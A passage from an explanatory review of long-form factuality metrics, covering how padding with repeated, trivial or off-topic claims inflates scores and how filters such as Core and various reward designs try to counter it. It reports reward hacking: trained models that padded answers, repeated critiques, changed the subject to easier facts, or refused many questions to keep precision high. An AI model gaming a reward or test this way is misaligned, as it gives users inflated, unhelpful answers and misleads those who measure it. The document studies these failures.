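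Splitting a response into claims can itself create such overlaps, so a model can receive credit for repeated facts even when it doesn't repeat itself. *FaStfact*'s objection is similar to one in *VERISCORE*, whose annotators noticed that SAFE had produced four overlapping claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums and one of the best in the world. They also found trivial claims that no writer had intended as padding, such as "3.2 is a number."

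### Repetition from added context

Scoring programs also create repetition when they add context to claims. "He was a director" is hard to check by itself, so a program may replace "he" with a name and a short description, which researchers call decontextualization. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) illustrates the effects with a false sentence about the filmmaker Quentin Tarantino: "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema." The score for this sentence depends on when the program adds the context.

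- With no added context, the splitter produces three claims. The checker accepts that he was a director and that he was highly influential, and rejects the 1930s. Precision is 67%.
- If the program adds context before splitting, the sentence also mentions that Tarantino is an American filmmaker. This becomes a fourth claim, which is true, and precision rises to 75%. The previous sentence has already yielded the same claim.
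- If the program adds context after splitting, the false date ends up in all three claims, and precision falls to 0%.

When Wanner and colleagues scored biographies by 12 language models, adding context before splitting the text into claims raised the average FActScore from 33.0% to 44.6%. Most of that rise seems legitimate, because a name makes a claim easier to check. But when the team removed redundant claims with Core's filter, the average number of claims per biography fell from 45.5 to 24.1 and the score fell to 40.9%. The filter missed some duplicates, including several versions of the claim that Dr. Dre was a rapper.

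The results without added context are an even bigger problem for F1@K. Filtering cut the average number of claims from 43.5 to 24.0, but precision only fell from 33.0% to 32.3%. Redundancy was common in these ordinary biographies but had little effect on precision, presumably because true and false claims were repeated at about the same rate. It can still inflate F1@K, because every redundant supported claim counts toward K. Multiplying the averages suggests that filtering cut the number of supported claims per biography from about 14 to 8.

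### Newer measures

F1@K is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main metric and treats the recall term as a measure of helpfulness. By that definition, an answer that paraphrases one fact twenty times is fully helpful when K is 20. Amatya and colleagues report that VeriScore still credits repeated claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects K as a poor estimate of how much an answer should contain and reports the number of supported claims instead, but repetition can raise that number too.

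Wan and colleagues tried giving the splitter more text at once. Its claim counts came closest to the human ones when it received at least 28 sentences together. (The annotators had started from the program's own output, which may flatter it.) They also replaced the recall term with

R = 2/(1 + e^(γ|S − K′|))

where S is the number of supported claims, K′ is the number of claims that annotators find in that particular answer, and γ sets how steep the penalty is. Recall now falls when S is too high as well as when it is too low. This penalizes a splitter that counts one fact twenty times. But an answer that makes a single true claim has S = K′ = 1 and gets full marks, so the formula no longer penalizes thin answers. It also needs a human count for every answer, which would be impractical in training.

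*TriQua* (2026) describes a metric that removes repeated facts before scoring. Its main test compares the metric's scores with human scores on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Those biographies weren't written to game a metric, so good agreement on them doesn't establish that the method would withstand padded biographies.

### Whether ordinary training finds the trick

Jiang and colleagues trained their models to pad by imitating examples that people had designed for the purpose, without using FActScore in the training. The experiment shows that someone can deliberately fool the metric with a small model and a handful of examples. It doesn't show whether a model trained to raise its FActScore would learn to pad on its own. The researchers raise this question about earlier work that optimized models for FActScore, but they didn't run such training.

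*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) offers some evidence from a different task, in which a model was trained with reinforcement learning to critique answers before judging them. Part of its reward depended on how closely its critiques matched human ones. When the team measured the match by recall, the model wrote far too many critiques. They switched to an F1 score, which also counts precision, but after extended training the model began repeating identical critiques. Its reward for the critiques kept rising while its reward for the final judgment fell. The team then changed the prompt that compares critiques so that it checks for repeated arguments first.

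This short account of engineering experience gives no figures, and the reward scored critiques instead of facts. Still, it describes a model that learned to repeat itself through reinforcement learning, without examples to imitate.

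## Core: keeping only unique and informative claims

Jiang and colleagues designed Core to discard trivial and repeated claims before the checking step. Core selects from all the claims in an answer and passes only the selected ones to the checker. Factual precision is then the share of selected claims that the evidence supports. Core does not change the splitter or the checker, so an evaluator can add it to FActScore, SAFE or VeriScore.

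### Selecting the claims

Core selects claims in four steps:

1. A small entailment model checks whether each claim follows from the sentence it came from, because splitters sometimes distort what a sentence says.
2. The model then checks every pair of claims, in both directions, to see whether one entails the other. For an answer with 45 claims, that means 1,980 checks.
3. A weighting function gives each claim a number, wᵢ, that is meant to reflect its importance.
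4. A solver chooses the set of claims with the highest total weight that satisfies two constraints.

The last step is an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. The variable xᵢ is 1 if Core keeps claim i and 0 if it drops it. The solver maximizes

Σ wᵢxᵢ

subject to these constraints:

- xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or claim j entails claim i, so Core can't keep both.
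- Σ pᵢxᵢ ≤ 0, where pᵢ = p − 1 if the source sentence entails the claim, and pᵢ = p if it doesn't.

The second constraint requires at least a share p of the selected claims to follow from their source sentences. To see why, suppose Core keeps m claims, of which k follow from their sentences. The sum is then

k(p − 1) + (m − k)p = mp − k

which is zero or less exactly when k/m is at least p. If p is 0.8, each faithful claim contributes −0.2 and each unfaithful one contributes 0.8, so Core needs four faithful claims for every unfaithful one it keeps. "Faithful" refers only to the answer's own wording here. A claim can follow from its sentence and still be false.

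The pairwise checks catch paraphrases anywhere in the answer, but they miss a claim that follows only from two others together. Suppose an answer says that a bridge opened in 1974, closed in 2024 and was open for 50 years. Any two of these claims imply the third, but none implies another by itself, so Core can keep all three.

### Weighting claims by surprisal

The simplest weighting function gives every claim a weight of 1. Jiang and colleagues show why this works badly, using a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins. The splitter produces four claims: that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, that he was a Command Module Pilot, and that he was a pilot. Each claim entails the next, so Core can keep only one. With uniform weights the four are tied, and the solver may keep "was a pilot", which would hide an error about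 the mission or the year.

Uniform weights also favour splitting claims as finely as possible. If the list contains both a compound claim and its two parts, Core keeps the parts because two claims weigh more than one. A sentence that praises someone's communication and interpersonal skills then counts as two claims.

Core needs a baseline of obvious claims so that it can favour informative ones. The evaluator supplies a set of bleached claims, which are very likely to be true of any subject in the domain. For biographies, Jiang and colleagues wrote nine templates: the subject is a person, breathes, exists, is a name, is unique, is famous, has some abilities, is a star, and is known to somebody. Fame is a reasonable guess for people with Wikipedia pages, though not for people in general. For other domains, an evaluator can write new templates or have a language model generate them.

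A claim's informativeness is its surprisal given the bleached claims, −log P(c | H), where c is the claim and H is the set of bleached claims. Word frequencies are a poor guide to this probability because people seldom write down the obvious. Few articles mention that a footballer breathes. Jiang and colleagues instead trained a model to estimate how probable one sentence is given another. Such models work best with short inputs, so Core compares the claim with one bleached claim at a time and uses the smallest result:

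w(c) = min over h in H of −log p(c | h)

A claim therefore has a low weight if any one of the bleached claims makes it likely. Core also subtracts a small constant, ε, from every weight. Without this step, the solver could keep a claim whose weight is zero, since keeping it would not lower the total.

Core uses a second entailment model as a backup. If a bleached claim entails the claim according to this model, Core is supposed to cap the claim's weight at zero before subtracting ε. The published formula for the cap is −log(1 − I), where I is 1 if there is such an entailment and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, this formula would cap the weights of informative claims at zero and leave those of trivial claims uncapped. The text makes clear that the reverse is intended, which −log I would achieve.

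### A worked example

Suppose a short biography of Joe Biden says in ten different ways that he is human. It also says, correctly, that he was born in Scranton and, incorrectly, that he studied law at Yale and was governor of Delaware. The evidence supports 11 of the 13 claims, so factual precision is 85%.

The ten paraphrases entail one another, so Core can keep at most one. Suppose the model estimates that "Biden is a human" has a probability of 0.98 given that Biden is a person. With natural logarithms, its weight is 0.02. Subtracting an ε of 0.01 leaves the weight slightly positive, so the claim would survive without the cap. The cap lowers the weight to −0.01, so the solver drops the claim. The other three claims are hard to guess and don't entail one another, so Core keeps them all.

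| | Claims counted | Supported claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 13 | 11 | 85% |
| Repeated claims removed | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Repeated and trivial claims removed | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The filter is less effective in Jiang and colleagues' example, nine claims about Adil Rami's football career. Core keeps four of them: he is a professional, he is a football player, he belongs to a squad and he is a center-forward. The last is false, and precision falls from 89% to 75%. A reader learns little more from the three true claims than that Rami plays football for a living.

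### Listing every possible answer

A model that does not know an answer could list all the possibilities and get credit for the correct one. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an answer stating that a coin lands both heads and tails. The splitter produces the compound claim and its two parts. The compound claim entails each part, so Core cannot keep it together with either one. With uniform weights, Core keeps both parts, one of which is true, and the answer scores 50%.

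With surprisal weights, Core prefers a compound claim c₁ to its parts c₂ and c₃ whenever

P(c₁) < P(c₂) × P(c₃)

where each probability is conditional on the bleached claims. For a fair coin, the right-hand side is 1/4. The left-hand side is close to zero, because a coin can't land both ways. Core therefore keeps the compound claim, which is false, and the answer scores 0.

This defence works only if some claim combines the alternatives. If a model writes "heads" in one sentence and "tails" in another, a splitter that works sentence by sentence won't produce the compound claim. The two statements contradict each other, but neither entails the other, so Core can keep both and the score returns to 50%. A rule against keeping contradictory claims might help, though Core would then need a way to choose which one to drop.

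### Results on padded text

Jiang and colleagues applied Core to Mistral's normal answers and to the padded answers from the models they had tuned. Each cell shows factual precision, in percent, before and after filtering.

| Topic and metric | Mistral, normal | Mistral, uninformative | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, uninformative | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 | 82.2 → 0.68 | 35.4 → 5.35 |
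| Biographies, FActScore with finer splitting | 53.9 → 48.3 | 75.9 → 43.6 | 78.1 → 26.0 | 78.1 → 2.16 | 40.5 → 7.32 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 | 70.3 → 0.35 | 36.0 → 4.37 |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 | 87.1 → 3.41 | 72.7 → 1.00 |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 | 75.8 → 1.68 | 80.7 → 1.22 |
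| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.23 | 87.3 → 1.76 | 49.5 → 0.0 | 39.5 → 0.07 |

After filtering, the padded answers score lower than the normal ones in every row. The smallest gap is 4.7 points, for uninformative biographies with finer splitting.

An extra run on geography shows that Core is still useful with VeriScore, a newer metric that extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable. Without Core, uninformative text scored 67.4%, lower than normal text at 78.7%, but repetitive text scored 78.9%. Adding Core reduced the uninformative score to 5.1% and the repetitive score to 12.7%, while the normal score fell only to 76.9%.

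Removing duplicates can't account for most of the fall in repetitive biographies' scores, from 78.0% to 21.9%. If each biography repeated one fact and Core reduced it to one claim, the biography would score 100% if the fact was true and 0% if it was false, so the average would stay close to 78%. One possibility is that surprisal weights favour the most specific version of a fact, which is also the most likely to be wrong. Another is that Core drops every claim in some biographies and the evaluator scores an empty list as zero. GPT-2's near-zero scores on uninformative text fit that second explanation. Jiang and colleagues don't report separate results for the two parts of the filter, so the table doesn't show whether either explanation is right.

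Core also largely prevents padding from hiding errors. In the experiment with damaged biographies, the clean versions score 49.6% after filtering and the damaged ones 41.0%, a gap of 8.6 points compared with 6.3 without Core. Adding ten uninformative sentences to a damaged biography raises its filtered score by 1.2 points, to 42.2%, and adding ten repetitive ones raises it by 2.0 points, to 43.0%. Without Core, the same additions raised the score by 9.3 and 8.5 points.

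The results are similar for culture and entertainment. Without filtering, fifty uninformative sentences raised the damaged texts' score from 72.4% to 82.2%, above the clean texts' 81.5%. With Core, the same sentences raised their score from 70.1% to 71.5%, well below the clean texts' 79.8%. Padding still adds one or two points under Core. That hardly matters when ranking finished answers, but training might reinforce padding for even a small advantage if it were consistent.

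### Effects on honest answers

Core also lowers the scores of Mistral's normal answers, by 0.4 to 5.6 points outside medicine. On the biographies that Wanner and colleagues scored, Core changed the average by at most 3.7 points across nine combinations of splitting, added context and checking, and the average rose slightly in one of them.

Scores for medical answers fell much more, from 83.4% to 71.3%. If Core removes general statements that are almost always right, the remaining claims will be wrong more often, and 71.3% may be a better guide to the parts a patient or doctor would need. But the entailment models may also have discarded sound medical claims. Human judgments of which claims Core should have kept could distinguish these explanations. Jiang and colleagues instead compared the scores of normal and padded text because, they say, reliable human labels for factual precision are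 hard to obtain.

In their one small human check, an annotator rated 40 ordinary Mistral answers for repetitiveness and triviality. Core had removed a large share of the claims from half of the answers and a small share from the other half. The heavily filtered answers averaged 2.85 for repetitiveness, against 2.80 for the others, and 1.70 for triviality, against 1.50. With 20 answers in each group, the differences amount to a total of one rating point for repetitiveness and four for triviality. These figures provide very little evidence that Core removes more from repetitive answers, although Jiang and colleagues describe the correlation as good.

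The choice of entailment model seems to matter less. Jiang and colleagues swapped in two other models on normal text, and the scores for individual answers correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. Padded text might expose more differences.

Filtering can also greatly change the score of a single answer. For one ordinary description of North Sentinel Island, Jiang and colleagues report that factual precision with and without Core differed by more than 80%. The splitter had produced 80 entries, including fragments such as "Despite the risks" and "In the 1970s", which aren't claims. This shows that a splitter can badly distort a score, but a developer who wanted to compare individual answers would also need to know that the filtered score was correct.

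Core can give very low scores to answers that are almost right. If the sentence about Collins gave the year as 1968, the evidence would support three of the four claims, for a score of 75% without Core. Core would keep only the most surprising claim, which contains the wrong year, and the score would be 0. A model trained on this score could do better by leaving out the year, or by writing only that Collins was a pilot. Precision still rewards safe, short answers after the filter is applied, so a developer would still need to measure how much an answer covers.

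### A claim can be surprising and irrelevant

A claim that is hard to guess has high surprisal even if it doesn't help answer the question. In the example of whether the bridge is safe to reopen, suppose that a model, given only that the bridge exists, assigns a probability of 0.1 to the claim that it is unsafe and 0.001 to the claim that it is 412 metres long. Their weights are 2.3 and 6.9, so the irrelevant length has three times the weight of the answer.

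Core uses the weights only to select claims. The code that Jiang and colleagues released returns a shorter list of claims, and the evaluator then calculates precision as usual, counting every claim equally. The four facts about the bridge in Answer C, from the first section, are all hard to guess and none entails another, so Core would keep them all. If the evidence supports them, the answer still has a factual precision of 100%, even though it doesn't say whether the bridge is safe.

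Equal counting also gives a claim that is just surprising enough to have a positive weight as much credit as a rare and important fact. For example, the nine biography templates don't strictly entail that a person has held a job or visited a city. If the models' scores reflect this, a biography could list many such claims and receive full credit for each.

Core has an optional relevance factor, which multiplies a claim's weight by 1 if its source sentence passes a test and by 0 if it fails. The published paper describes this as an adjustment that an evaluator can make, but in the first version, from July 2024, Jiang and colleagues wrote that they "end up using" it. The biography results are the same in both versions, so the reported biography runs probably included the factor.

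That factor seems unlikely to catch facts like the bridge's length. Its prompt comes from *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a benchmark for automatic fact-checkers, which uses check-worthiness to skip subjective statements, common sense and facts the user already knows. The bridge's length is none of these. The factor also tests the whole sentence, so an irrelevant claim can pass because it shares a sentence with a relevant one. The experiments didn't test how well the factor handles irrelevant facts, since the padded texts contained trivial and repeated claims about the right person.

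Evaluators who install the code should also check its weights, which are uniform by default, so the basic version removes duplicates but not trivial claims. The page includes an example with the nine biography templates, but it has a comma only after the first. Python joins adjacent strings that have no comma between them, so anyone who copies the example gets two bleached claims instead of nine, with eight statements run together in the second.

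### What training against Core might produce

Nobody appears to have trained a model to score well after Core's filtering. The tuned models had learned to write exactly what Core removes. Rewarding the filtered score would encourage text that Core keeps, and an obvious candidate is unique, true facts about the subject that don't answer the question. In a separate experiment with a reward that counts supported claims, Amatya and colleagues found that filler claims raised the reward. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Core may not stop every kind of text designed to inflate a score.

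Some later work filters claims with a prompt instead of an integer program. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* gives a language model the user's query and a list of candidate claims, with instructions to remove duplicates, keep only claims that are essential and highly relevant to the query, and present any conflicting claims as conflicting evidence. This prompt covers relevance and contradiction, which Core's constraints leave out. But it relies on the model's judgment of what is essential, and a generator could learn to exploit mistakes in that judgment.

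*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to remove redundant claims. The model receives a sentence and all the claims from it, explains which are redundant, and selects a set that preserves all the unique information. This should handle cases where a splitter turns one fact into several claims. But because it works on one sentence at a time, it wouldn't remove the repetition if ten separate sentences stated that Biden is a human. Core instead compares claims across the whole answer.

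### Other ways to weight claims

Evaluators distinguished important facts from minor ones well before language models could write long answers. In the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004 to evaluate summaries, several people summarize the same material, and a fact's weight is the number of their summaries that include it. Around the same time, the question-answering contests at TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST, divided facts into "vital" and "okay" nuggets. Only vital nuggets counted toward recall. An okay nugget only allowed the answer to be somewhat longer before a length penalty applied. Irrelevant facts earned no credit and added to the answer's length.

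*MAD-Fact* (2025) automates the Pyramid method. Several language models answer the same question, and a program splits these reference answers into claims and merges those with the same meaning. A claim that appears in f of the G reference answers goes into layer G − f + 1. With five reference answers, a claim that appears in all five goes into layer 1, which has the highest weight, and a claim that appears in only one goes into layer 5.

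*MAD-Fact*'s weighting is almost the opposite of Core's. If every model begins a biography of Rami by stating that he is a footballer, that claim gets the highest possible weight in *MAD-Fact* and a fairly low one in Core. An obscure, irrelevant fact gets a high weight in Core but a low one in *MAD-Fact*, because few other models would mention it. Agreement between answers is therefore a better defence against irrelevant details such as the bridge's length. But it may also undervalue a decisive fact. If only one of the five models knows that two cables have lost 30% of their steel, that claim gets the lowest weight even though it settles the question. And if the reference models all tend to pad their answers with the same facts, the padding gets the highest weight.

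*Beyond Precision* applies its weights to the reference facts used to measure recall, so covering an important fact, such as a core biographical detail, raises recall more than covering a peripheral one. An irrelevant claim can't raise recall unless it matches a reference fact, but it can still raise factual precision if the evidence supports it.

Weights also matter for errors, since a mistake about the main point does more harm than one in an aside. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) uses VITALERRORS, a dataset of answers with errors in key information, and finds that existing metrics often fail to distinguish these answers from much better ones. The paper's own VITAL metrics, which evaluate the accuracy and coverage of key information, improve moderately on ordinary precision and recall. The versions that assess the whole response reflect key errors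 best.

The same paper has a language model rank claims by importance but does not specify how to turn the ranks into weights. One option is to lower the weight by a fixed amount at each rank. Four claims might have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the first would account for 40% of the total. This assumes that every claim is strictly more important than the next, which the paper describes as too strong for most answers. Three of the four facts in Answer C, for instance, are equally useless to someone asking whether the bridge is safe, but the ranking would still have to place one above the others.

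## Meta's factuality training and the answers that changed the subject

The models that gamed FActScore in Jiang and colleagues' experiments learned to pad by imitating padded text. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a team at Meta and the University of Washington trained a model without such examples, rewarding it for claims that web search results supported, and it still padded its answers. Some answers moved from the question to a related subject, where the model could state many facts with little risk of error.

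The team wanted to improve the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. On six sets of factual questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% factual precision, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. The team suspected that developers had trained reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and set out to train it on factual questions instead.

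### The training and the reward

Meta's team started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. A larger model wrote 7,000 practice questions, such as why some materials conduct electricity better than others. For 3,000 of these, the small model wrote ten answers each, and the team trained it to imitate the answer with the highest factual precision. This first stage raised average precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5.

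Reinforcement learning on the other 4,000 questions came next, with four answers to each. The team scored the answers with its own version of VeriScore, which processes claims in parallel and takes less than five seconds per answer instead of about two minutes. The reward for an answer was

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that the search results support. J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count. An answer in the wrong format scored −1.

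- The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. It discourages false claims.
- The second term discourages thin answers. Because of the logarithm, each further claim adds less: going from 10 supported claims to 20 adds 0.65 before weighting, and going from 40 to 50 adds 0.22.
- The third term discourages answers that are accurate and detailed but don't help the person who asked.

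Training for factuality risks producing thin answers. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave an answer 1 point if the evidence supported every claim and 0 otherwise, minus small penalties for garbled text and sparse content. In one version of this training, the share of correct claims in biographies by Qwen3-4B, a small model, rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 8.0. The model also learned to refuse about 30% of the biography questions.

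### Immigration law instead of Leon Wildes

In an early experiment at Meta, a model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" Wildes founded an immigration law firm in New York. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then offered information on immigration law instead and gave a long list of correct facts about it. The answer had high precision and many supported claims, but almost none of them were about Wildes.

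Some invented numbers show why such an answer pays. Suppose a model knows only that Wildes is an immigration attorney.

| What the model writes | F | T | F/(T + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one fact it knows | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| That fact and ten guesses about his life, two of them right | 3 | 11 | 0.25 |
| That fact and twenty claims about immigration law, nineteen of them right | 20 | 21 | 0.91 |

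As with the padding that hid errors in FActScore results, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds the current value of F/(T + 1), regardless of what the user asked. A model that is unsure about a person's life can therefore raise its score by moving to a subject it knows better. Admitting ignorance first probably does not lower the score, because VeriScore is not designed to verify statements like "details are not readily available".

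The Meta team imagined an extreme case of this, a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. It would be useless but would score very well on accuracy and detail. If the article contained 100 supported claims, the precision term would be 100/101, or 0.99, for every question, and only J would depend on what was asked.

### What each term did to the answers

The team trained versions of the model with different reward terms and tested them on the six sets of questions. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which OpenAI's GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original Llama model's, so 50% would mean no overall change. The claim counts are averages per answer.

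| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, light detail weight | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
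| All three, heavy detail weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Trained with the precision term alone, the model made more supported claims than the original and fewer than half as many unsupported ones, but GPT-4o usually preferred the original's answers. Adding the detail term improved both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell further. A developer who looked only at the two factuality scores would have picked the version with the lowest win rate in the table.

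When the team added the detail term, the average answer gained 8.3 supported claims and only 0.4 unsupported ones, so precision rose along with detail. This is odd because a model that adds detail normally has to use facts it is less sure of, which should lower precision. If the new claims were simply additions, about 95% of them were right, compared with about 70% of the claims in the version without the detail term. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have found that many reliable new facts about the subjects of the questions. When the team looked at the answers, it found more general statements that were correct but less pertinent. These raised the count of supported claims, and they also raised precision because they were more likely to be correct than the rest of the answer.

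When the relevance term was present, by contrast, adding the light detail weight brought 3.8 more supported claims and 2.0 more unsupported ones, so about two-thirds of the net additions were supported. That is close to the precision of the answers as a whole, as one would expect if the model were adding ordinary detail about the subject. These figures are differences between averages for separately trained models, so they can't be used to identify which claims were new, but they are consistent with the team's description.

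It is less clear that the detail term caused the extra padding. At a weight of 0.01, going from 30.0 supported claims to 38.3 raises that term by only 0.002, while the precision term, calculated from the average counts, rises by about 0.04. Nearly all the reward for the extra claims therefore came from the precision term, which the first version also had. The detail term may have pushed the model slightly toward padding, which the precision term then rewarded. Some of the increase may also be due to chance, since the ablation gives one result per setting and no margins of error.

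The heavy detail weight had a more predictable effect. It produced the most supported claims in the table, 88% more than the original model, but also 17.0 unsupported ones. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, adding another claim raises the expected reward at λ = 0 only if the claim has more than a 73% chance of being right, while at λ = 0.1 the threshold drops to 65%. The win rate fell below 50% again, even with the relevance term still in place.

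The team also tried direct preference optimization on pairs of answers collected in advance. This method makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. The better answer was the one with higher factual precision, and the two had to be within 10% of each other in length. Precision reached 67.8%, but the win rate was only 37.8%. Matching the lengths kept the model from simply writing less, but the answers still became less useful.

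### How the relevance term works

The judge that decides J is the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It writes its own answer to the question and then decides whether the new answer is better than its own. Its instructions are not to check facts, since the first term handles those, and not to let length influence the verdict. The paper calls this the relevance term, but the prompt doesn't mention relevance. The criteria in the prompt are how well each answer follows the user's instructions and how high its quality is.

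That raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, but it lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one per answer. It is a good result for a small judge that takes little compute. The team chose this version as its main model.

The bonus for beating the reference answer can be too small to change which answer wins. In the bridge example from the first section, Answer B settles the question with two supported claims, while Answer C lists four without settling it. With λ = 0, B scores 2/3 (0.67) and C scores 4/5 (0.80). If the judge prefers B, but not C, to the reference answer, a bonus of 0.1 raises B only to 0.77, so C still wins. The bonus would have to exceed about 0.13 for B to win.

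C's lead comes entirely from the 1 in the denominator. As Amatya and colleagues point out, that 1 makes the precision term higher for answers with more claims at equal precision, even when λ is 0. The effect is large for short answers, especially direct replies of one or two sentences, and small for long ones. An answer with 30 supported claims and no errors scores 0.97, and one with 60 scores 0.98, so a bonus of 0.1 outweighs the difference.

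In long answers, the incentive to pad comes mainly from errors. Suppose an answer has 30 supported claims out of 40 and the judge prefers it to the reference, for a total of 0.83. If padding loses the judge's preference, it would take 25 true but irrelevant claims to make up for the loss. If the judge's verdict doesn't change, even one such claim raises the total. J is also all or nothing, so an answer that beats the reference comfortably can include some padding and keep the whole bonus.

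By the same arithmetic, reciting the Wikipedia article would still score 0.99 without the bonus, more than that good answer scores with it, so the relevance term doesn't remove the incentive to use the trick. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already writes now and then, and a model asked about saltwater barriers is very unlikely to recite an article on something else, which is probably why it didn't learn the trick. Training also penalized drifting far from the starting model. Among four ordinary answers with similar precision, a bonus of 0.1 can easily decide which one scores best, but it would do less against a model that had already found a very high-scoring kind of padding.

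A larger μ would put Answer B ahead, but would also give more influence to a judge that ignores facts. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, another small model, on an LLM judge's ratings alone. The share of incorrect claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%.

The relevance term also does little against padding that stays on the subject. In the Meta paper, the main model's answer to "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" gives the hospital's address and its founding in 1736 twice each, says that it offers a broad range of specialties, and notes that, like many healthcare facilities, it responded to COVID-19. Core is designed to remove repeated and nearly trivial claims like these. The original model's answer was more specific but much less reliable. It claimed, for example, that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine had worked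 at Bellevue as a psychiatrist. A reader would be better off with the main model's answer, but its count of supported claims overstates how much they would learn.

### How much the win rates prove

The case for the relevance term rests on the win rate, which depends on the judge. The team used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge in training and GPT-4o in the evaluation. It also used a general Llama model to extract and check claims during training, but VeriScore's original specialized models in the evaluation. The gains are therefore unlikely to come from quirks of one judge or checker.

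Two language models can still prefer the same kinds of answers. *RLAR* (2026) describes models that wrote answers 30% longer after training with GPT-5 as the judge than after training that relied partly on fixed rules. A shared preference for length might help explain why training against one judge also raises scores from another. It can't easily explain the low win rates, since the version trained on precision and detail made more claims than the original model but lost more often than any other version in the table.

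The win rate also has little to do with accuracy. GPT-4o preferred the reasoning model QwQ-32B to its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen 2.5 32B, in 68.0% of comparisons, although QwQ's factual precision was 13 points lower. If GPT-4o gave Meta's precision-only model little credit for making fewer errors, a reader who cared about accuracy might prefer that model to the original despite its 43.5% win rate. The two trained versions have similar precision, so this problem doesn't affect the comparison between their win rates, 43.5% without the relevance term and 54.4% with it.

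The results also varied across question sets. The main model's win rate was 65.2% on LongFact, whose style the practice questions imitated, and 59.8% on biographies. On the other four sets it was between 47.1% and 52.8%. The lowest figure came from Factory-Hard, a set chosen for its difficulty, where the number of supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2. The model had no search engine, so it either recalled far more than before or switched to easier material, as it had with Leon Wildes. The low win rate suggests the second explanation. But supported claims also rose by 44% on biographies, where the win rate was high, so a rise in supported claims didn't always come with a low win rate.

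People could settle such questions by reading the answers, but the team did not run a human evaluation, citing a cost of about $4 per answer. They also did not count how many of the supported claims were irrelevant. Their evidence of padding is the win rates, the Wildes example and their own reading. Amatya and colleagues later retrained the model for about a tenth as many steps and did not reproduce the published gains.

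### The same padding in another model

There is independent evidence that a reward based on supported claims produces padding. Chen, Asai and colleagues, whose only institution in common with the Meta team is the University of Washington, trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore's factual precision as the reward. The share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%. But the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares answers with a baseline's, also fell, from 54.7% to 42.2%. They stopped this training after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, to prevent worse damage. They found that the resulting answers contained true but irrelevant information and broad, trivially true statements.

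They replaced claim counting with a binary reward. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved documents, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds one. Adding true claims can't raise the reward, whether or not the answer contains an error. With this reward, the share of incorrect claims fell to 37.5% and the AlpacaEval win rate stayed at 53.9%. In biographies, the model mostly removed incorrect claims, as the average number of claims dropped from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

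This reward removes the incentive to pad but gives no reason to be specific. "That may depend on conditions" contradicts nothing, so it gets the full reward of 1. Answer C also gets 1, and so does Answer B if it is correct. Chen and colleagues relied on a penalty for drifting from the original model to keep the answers informative. When they made the penalty too weak, the model wrote short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell.

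## An independent reproduction that counted filler claims

Both *Learning to Reason for Factuality* and Chen and colleagues report that models trained to make more supported claims added irrelevant facts, but neither paper counts them. Amatya and colleagues counted them in October 2026. They retrained models with five factuality methods, including Meta's, and had a language model label each claim in the answers as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. Supported but irrelevant claims count as filler.

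### Five methods on one model

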